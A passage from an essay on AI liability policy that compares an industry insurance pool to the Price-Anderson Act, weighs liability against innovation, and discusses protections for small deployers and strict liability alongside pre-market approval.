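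The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes the owners of American nuclear reactors share the cost of a large accident. Each site must carry about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, all the owners contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion, so each has a reason to care about its competitors' safety. A similar pool of AI developers could compensate the victims of a serious attack on a hospital, but not those of a trillion-dollar disaster. The Act also caps the industry's liability, and a similar cap for AI would leave the largest losses with people who never agreed to the risk.

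### The cost to innovation

Opponents of stronger liability argue that it would keep useful systems off the market. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas, argues that different liability rules in each state would hold back innovation and disadvantage smaller developers. He also thinks it is too early to rely on existing tort law, because standards for AI are still forming. Weil (2025) replies in *The Case for AI Liability* that a ten-year federal ban on state AI rules, which Frazier supported, would remove emerging forms of accountability and put nothing in their place.

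The vaccine lawsuits show that the danger is real. Vaccines protect many people who never pay for them, and manufacturers could not charge those people to cover the cost of lawsuits. AI developers may face the same problem. If a developer paid for all the harm its system caused but collected only a small part of the benefit, it might withdraw a system that did far more good than harm. Government therefore has reason to subsidise such a system or share the cost of injuries, perhaps through a fund. The risk of withdrawal is still a poor reason to deny the patient compensation, because he would then be paying for the innovation himself.

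Smaller companies would need some protection. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* is wary of expanding tort law, but questions whether users and small businesses with little technical expertise should bear all the risks of AI. Under the AI LEAD Act, a Senate proposal described in National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a company that deployed an AI system could ask to leave a lawsuit if the developer was available and able to pay. This would protect the design firm if it had not changed or misused the agent, and the patient could still sue the developer.

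Strict liability also interferes less with innovation than pre-market approval, because a developer could release a system without waiting for permission, as long as it paid for any damage the system caused. In *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, Sharkey (2024) argues for using both, as the United States does for medical products, because lawsuits can reveal dangers while regulators are still learning what rules to write. This approach works when an accident is small enough for the victims to sue and the regulator to respond.
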